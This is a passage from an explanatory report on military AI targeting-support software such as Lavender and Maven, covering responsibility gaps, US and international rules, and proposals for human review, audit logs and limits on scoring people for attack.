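Hathaway, who wrote the reform part of *"Mistakes" in War* without Khan, doubts that more prosecutions would prevent such deaths. She would put more weight on the state's obligation to correct a system that keeps producing the same mistakes. Her argument is persuasive for the invented strike, because punishing the analyst would leave the threshold at 70. But each official can easily leave a whole state's obligation to someone else, so a named person would still need to be in charge of the correction.

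### Whether a responsibility gap exists when a person approves

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may do things that neither the maker nor the user could foresee. In Matthias's view, nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame.

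Robert Sparrow applied this kind of reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered a case in which such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might make its own choices, or to blame a commander who could not control those choices. He also thought it would make no sense to punish the machine. Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

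Neither argument fits the strike on the midwife's house. The attack needed the general's approval, and he was free to refuse. This kind of mistake was also predictable, since the manual stated how often it occurred. Between them, the six people knew or could easily have found everything they needed to save her. Drinkall describes the gap as a worry that when people and AI work together, agency becomes so distributed that it is hard to tell who is responsible. That describes this strike better than Matthias's original argument does.

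The original argument is stronger when the person approving the strike has no real chance to detect the error. No one would have done anything wrong if the phone records had been current, the video had shown only men and the manual had mentioned no weakness, but the software had still misread the house for reasons nobody could reconstruct. Pacholska would reply that an honest informant can cause the same result, and that this gap comes from the law's treatment of reasonable mistakes rather than from AI. She is right about blame, but investigators can ask an informant how he knew, and he may deserve punishment if he lied. If no one can explain the software's output, the inquiry may never establish why the family died.

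Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish cases in which nobody deserves blame from cases in which nobody can explain to the people affected, or to the public, what happened. They add a gap in "active responsibility", which arises when people do not know what they are supposed to prevent, or cannot prevent it. They reject both the idea that AI makes such gaps unavoidable and the idea that it changes nothing. On this view, six people share responsibility for the midwife's death, and the army could have made each of them aware of their share in advance. The colonel, for example, was responsible for finding out how many civilian homes a lower threshold would add.

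Spreading responsibility across several people is more convincing than claiming that nobody is responsible, but it does not produce a conviction, because criminal law does not add six people's small failings together into one crime. It also makes each person more careless if they assume someone else has checked. The lawyer trusted the analyst, and the general trusted both. The general saw two approvals, but neither had added anything to the original label.

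### Blame for the person nearest to the strike

An army under pressure to blame someone would probably choose the analyst. It would have a computer log of the one minute he spent on a house where seven people died. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, although he had little control over either.

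Khyati Singh makes a similar point about targeting in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). If the law puts the whole burden on the last operator, he becomes responsible for outcomes he could not realistically have predicted or prevented. This applies to the analyst, who did not choose to have 400 nominations in a shift, but not to the general. He was even closer to the strike, but he had the power to change how his staff worked.

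Elish's examples come mostly from civilian technology, such as airliners and a nuclear power station. In military cases, the more common danger may be that nobody takes the blame. As far as is publicly known, the United States has not punished anyone for the deaths at Barisha or Minab.

### Legal judgements made before the approval

Drawing on reports about Lavender and the Israeli army's other targeting programs, Dorsey and Bo argue that decision support shapes legally important decisions well before a commander approves a strike. They say it can limit people's part in those decisions or even exclude them. In the invented strike, the folder had already classified the house as a military objective and its civilian risk as zero when it reached the general. If he accepted both, he had no legal question left to decide, although his approval looks like the point at which someone applied the law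 to the house.

An early figure can also influence a person who thinks the decision through. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. If the software estimates two civilian deaths and a later report suggests fifteen, a commander may settle on five. The judgement is his own, but he would probably have made a different one if he had seen the report first.

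The opposing view is that commanders have always relied on reports they could not check themselves. A general in 1944 could not visit the farmhouse his scouts had described or translate an intercepted message. If the law required such checks, no army could lawfully fight. Pacholska accordingly treats it as irrelevant whether a mistake came from advanced software or from human sentries. The commander's legal responsibility depends on whether he met his duty to verify.

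This reply is right for a single target but weaker for a list of thousands. A scout who mistakes a midwife's house for a command post makes one mistake, but software that associates night-time visitors with command posts may also flag every other midwife in the town, the all-night pharmacy and the taxi office. When three scouts agree, a commander has some reason for confidence because each of them looked. A folder that combines phone records, vehicle counts and a satellite image may seem to contain three sources, even if the only evidence that the house is military is one old phone record.

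Speed could also change the legal standard. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if fast, software-driven targeting becomes normal, courts and armies will accept its checks as all that is "feasible" and its mistakes as "reasonable". The risk is real because the standard refers to what a competent commander would do, and commanders learn that from one another. But common practice alone does not determine what is reasonable, so a court could still ask whether the army had to work so fast.

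*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes between inherent and induced shortages of time. An incoming missile creates an inherent shortage. The analyst with 400 nominations had an induced one, because his own headquarters had decided how many targets it wanted. An army should not be able to excuse a missing check by citing a deadline it set itself.

### What would make approval a real decision

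Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that the presence of a human does not guarantee judgement, and that people need time and space to deliberate. Singh proposes three conditions: the operator must be able to explain why the software recommends the target, have enough time for a legal assessment, and be free to reject the recommendation. A fourth condition, a record of what each person saw and did, would let someone else check whether the army had met the other three.

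Time is the hardest of these to provide. If the analyst had spent 15 minutes on each nomination, he would have checked 32 in a shift instead of 400. The army would have needed more than twelve times as many analysts, or far fewer strikes. It could limit the added work by having analysts spend more time where mistakes are most likely, for example on homes with scores just above the threshold, and less on a tank in an open field. This would still slow strikes somewhat, and an army that accepts no delay has decided to skip some feasible checks.

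Singh thinks operators should know what data the software used and what it cannot tell apart, though he does not expect them to understand its code. For this house, that information would have fitted on one screen: "Phone registered to an enemy major three years ago. Frequent cars at night. Cannot distinguish a command post from a business with night-time visitors." Most analysts would then have wanted to see who was visiting, so the screen should also link to the video.

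Operators need to be able to refuse a recommendation in practice as well as under the regulations. Singh would let an operator reject even a high-confidence recommendation on a "gut feeling". That is sensible as long as a gut feeling can only stop a strike, since it is a poor reason to approve one. The analyst also needs to know that refusing will not harm his career. If his superiors judge him by the number of targets he confirms, as members of Israel's targets division said theirs did, each refusal counts against him. A nomination that nobody has approved by the deadline should lapse.

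The record should include the date of the newest image anyone opened, the time each person spent, the score, the threshold and the name of whoever last changed it. It would have kept the analyst from taking all the blame, because it would have shown his workload and the colonel's decision as well as his one-minute check. It would also make it harder for the state's lawyers to call a skipped check a reasonable mistake. For that reason, people outside the army should be able to read it too. An inspector from outside the chain of command would need access without asking the general first.

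These conditions cannot apply with equal strictness to every attack. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, the general may have two minutes, and the law allows him to act on what he can learn in that time. But much of the checking can happen earlier. Analysts could have identified the midwife's house months before and put it on the no-strike list, so that even a general with two minutes would have had a warning.

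## Rules for military decision support, and what they leave out

The law of armed conflict does not specify how long an officer must examine a software recommendation or what the officer must know about the software. States have begun to write more specific rules for military AI, but the strictest mostly concern autonomous weapons, and those that cover decision support are mostly promises.

| Instrument | Does it cover software that only recommends? | Is it legally binding? |
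|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapons | It binds the Pentagon, which can change it |
| US defence bill for 2027 | Yes, in both chambers' versions | Only if Congress enacts it |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, as a form of military AI | No |
| REAIM summit documents | Yes, as a form of military AI | No |
| NATO's principles for AI, 2021 | Yes | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | Undecided |
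| UN exchanges on military AI, June 2026 | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | No, it excludes military use | Yes, for civilian AI |

### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) quoted the phrase in a letter to Congress and argued that federal law does not clearly require real human control.

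The directive does not define how much judgement is appropriate. Lushenko, who surveyed officers at the US war colleges, says in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that such phrases are open to interpretation. Some people argue, for example, that designers can build the checks into the weapon itself.

The strike on the school in Minab probably satisfied the directive. As far as is publicly known, people approved the coordinates and the missiles flew to them. The outdated label came from a database and any recommendation came from Maven's software, neither of which is a weapon. President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that he "wouldn't allow AI" to make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). That assurance has the same limit, because commanders could honor it while taking nearly all their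 targets from Maven.

The executive branch can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. His memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who should provide it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already made fast adoption the priority and included decision support among the tasks for new AI agents.

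Rules on buying software could require human oversight before anyone uses a system. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. Planners must write strategies for areas such as testing, cybersecurity and support, but no required document deals specifically with human oversight of AI. Guidance on oversight and the origin of training data is scattered across supplementary documents, so each office has to interpret it for itself.

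A careful office can still write oversight requirements into its contracts. Lugo and Davis used an invented programme, so their study does not show how many real offices leave these requirements out.

### What Congress has proposed

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Parts of these bills went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which would require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" for autonomous weapons and for other military AI used in targeting. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank,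 called this a "big change". Neither version had become law by early December.

Both versions would probably cover Maven, but the Senate's definition fits weapons better because it requires that a person can "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Maven itself uses no force, so its operators have no use of force by the system to terminate. They need to know whether the label they are looking at is ten years old. Another part of the Senate bill would help them more, because it would train staff to question and override an AI system's output.

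Congress could usefully apply a test from Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill to decision support. The bill would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if the system made no more errors than a trained person doing a similar job. According to Just Security, in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Under such a test, the Pentagon could not have used that version to nominate targets. The test would not have saved the school in Minab, however, because software that recognises every tank can still repeat a wrong database entry.

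The proposals concentrate on the final decision to use force. Just Security warns that AI used earlier, to nominate targets or analyze patterns of life, may not trigger any objection. The proposals also set no limit on the pace of strikes. The Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a government version of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven's workflows in the Iran war. Those workflows helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

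### Declarations without legal force

The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support, and recommends that states train users to guard against automation bias. International summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar commitments. At the first summit, the Dutch government launched an expert commission, GC REAIM, which published its guidance as *Responsible by Design* (2025).

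Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that these initiatives rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties. The criticism seems fair, because a state could endorse all of these documents and still give its analysts only a minute to check each target. Still, critics at home can quote the declarations when their government falls short of them.

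In 2021 NATO adopted principles for the use of AI, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability, which apply to decision support as well as to weapons. Its members also want the speed this software offers. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog notes that US, British and NATO strategies treat data, rather than robots, as the most important military resource of the coming decade. In 2025 British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia, and presented it as a way to shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

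China's government said in a 2021 position paper on military AI that weapon systems should remain under human control. Like the requirement in the US directive, this one applies to the weapon, so a Chinese military staff could meet it while taking its whole target list from software, as long as a person launched each missile.

### The UN talks of November 2026

The most likely source of a binding treaty was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the conference, most of them favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus,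 so any member can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed.

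States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend what legal force the text should have. Løvold sympathises with the states that wanted a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to Russian and US opposition.

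Even a strong treaty from these talks would probably not have covered Lavender or Maven, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision support: states could add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. Since November, the first option has looked poor. The same states would have the same veto, and a wider subject would give them more to object to.

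The UN General Assembly could provide a separate process, and no single state can veto its resolutions. In December 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI (Acheson, 2025). A later resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where governments and other organisations could discuss decision support but not adopt rules. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states either, and this route is open mainly because it commits states to less.

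For those exchanges, Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". In the same month, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked states and companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. More than 200 groups and advocates supported the call, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They argued that human approval could become "rubber-stamping".

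The proposed moratorium depends heavily on the word "basis". A Ukrainian operator who sees a howitzer in a video after software has flagged it could say that what he saw was the basis for his decision. An Israeli officer who had read one other report could say that a Lavender score was not the basis for his. Without a definition, armies would decide for themselves whether they were complying.

### How data passes from one set of rules to another

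Suppose a phone company records which masts a customer's phone uses so it can run its network and bill him. Privacy law usually limits what the company may do with the records. A foreign intelligence service then obtains them, and its country's privacy law gives foreigners little protection. An army's software adds the records to a pattern of life and proposes the customer as a target. The lawyer who reviews the strike has to ask whether the evidence is reliable and the target is military, but does not have to ask whether the army should have had the records.

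European Union data protection law does not cover national security, which remains the responsibility of member states. The EU AI Act bans software that predicts from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not stop an army from using software to predict that a person is a fighter and propose them for attack.

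US rules mainly protect Americans, but the people whom US forces might score for a strike are nearly all foreigners living abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702* explains that critics object to the law because this collection can also sweep in Americans' communications. The Senate's defence bill would ban certain uses of military AI for domestic surveillance, and Anthropic's contract limit on surveillance also covered only Americans.

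There are good reasons for some of these exemptions. An army cannot ask an enemy officer for permission to intercept his calls, and publishing what it collects would help him hide. These reasons justify secret collection for a military purpose, but they are a much weaker justification for feeding a whole population's billing records into software that ranks people for attack.

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) propose a right to keep one's personal data out of AI targeting systems. They write for Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. The group also wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they agree on international rules, and companies to be required to protect people's right to refuse.

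In practice, the people who most need this right could rarely use it. A man in Gaza cannot send a refusal to Unit 8200 and expect the unit to respect it. Fighters would refuse too, so an army might treat a refusal as suspicious. To leave someone's data out, the army would also have to recognise his phone and face in everything it collected, which would require more surveillance of him.

The right could work better against companies. A phone company or cloud provider could promise not to pass customers' data to targeting systems, and customers could sue if it broke the promise. Such a promise would not affect calls that an agency intercepts itself, or companies that a government can compel to cooperate.

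Human Rights Watch would instead put the duty on the armed forces, by barring targeting systems from using data gathered in breach of human rights law. The rule would not depend on civilians knowing that anyone was watching them. But officers would need a record of where each piece of data came from, and Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's core buying rules give little guidance on tracking this, even for training data. An army that considers its mass surveillance lawful would also see no reason to exclude the resulting data.

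### The Lantos Commission hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, heard five witnesses on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, mentions decision-support systems. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

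One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, had argued after the first months of the Iran war that AI-enabled conflict on this scale would test the limits of protecting civilians (Feldstein 2026, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*). Two other witnesses came from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. The commission also entered +972's investigation of Lavender into its record.

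The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers, so no one there could explain what the military would lose if the process were slower. The commission cannot write laws or change the defence bill, but its hearing could put evidence before members of Congress while the bill was still unfinished.

### Five proposals and what they would cost

The main proposals would act at different steps between collecting data and assessing a strike.

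| Proposal | Step it would change | Main cost to the military |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of software | Before use, and after major changes | Slower updates |
| Ban on scoring people | Finding patterns and nomination | Fewer leads on fighters who hide among civilians |
| Minimum time for review | Validation | More analysts or fewer strikes |
| Audit logs | Every step | Storage, and evidence that others can use against commanders |
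| Casualty reporting | Assessment | Investigators and bad publicity |

Audit logs and casualty reports would delay strikes less than other requirements would. The Pentagon could not say whether AI contributed to the 2024 strikes in Iraq, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, and logs would have settled the question. Together with casualty reports, logs would also let analysts compare strikes with and without Maven, a comparison that was missing for Somalia. Several of the Senate bills require records, but Just Security finds that few require reports of civilian harm, and none systematically requires a civilian harm assessment specific to AI.

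A minimum review time could prevent deaths, whereas a log mostly helps to explain them. It may also require fewer people than expected. If two analysts each spent half an hour on every one of the 2,000 targets in the Pentagon official's declaration, they would need 2,000 hours, or four days' work for about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large army could find that many analysts, though they would also need current images. A small army would have more difficulty, and any army would need an exception for a launcher about to fire.

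Critics of such checks worry most about a war between major powers. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that procedures built for fighting insurgents would suit a war with China, which would differ greatly in pace and scale (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concedes that AI can process information at a scale and speed no human team can match. But many targets in a war between major powers would be warships and missile batteries, which often have few civilians nearby and would need only a short check.

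Additional Protocol I requires its members to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but it is unclear whether software that only recommends targets falls into any of these categories. If it did, lawyers could ask before anyone used it how often it errs and what kinds of people it mistakes for fighters. A single review would soon be out of date, so retraining the software or lowering its threshold for recommending a target should require a new one.

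A ban on scoring people for attack would change the most. It would have ruled out Lavender's list but still allowed Delta's users to mark howitzers and Maven to detect vehicles. It would have little effect on Ukraine, because Russian soldiers mostly wear uniforms and fight from recognisable positions. An army fighting Hamas would lose a quick way to find members it had never investigated, and would have to go back to naming them by hand.

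Such a ban would be hard to enforce. An agency could rank a million people to decide whom to watch, then pass the top hundred names to the army as ordinary intelligence. Inspectors would have to trace each name back to its source, so the ban would work only if the agency and the army both kept audit logs.
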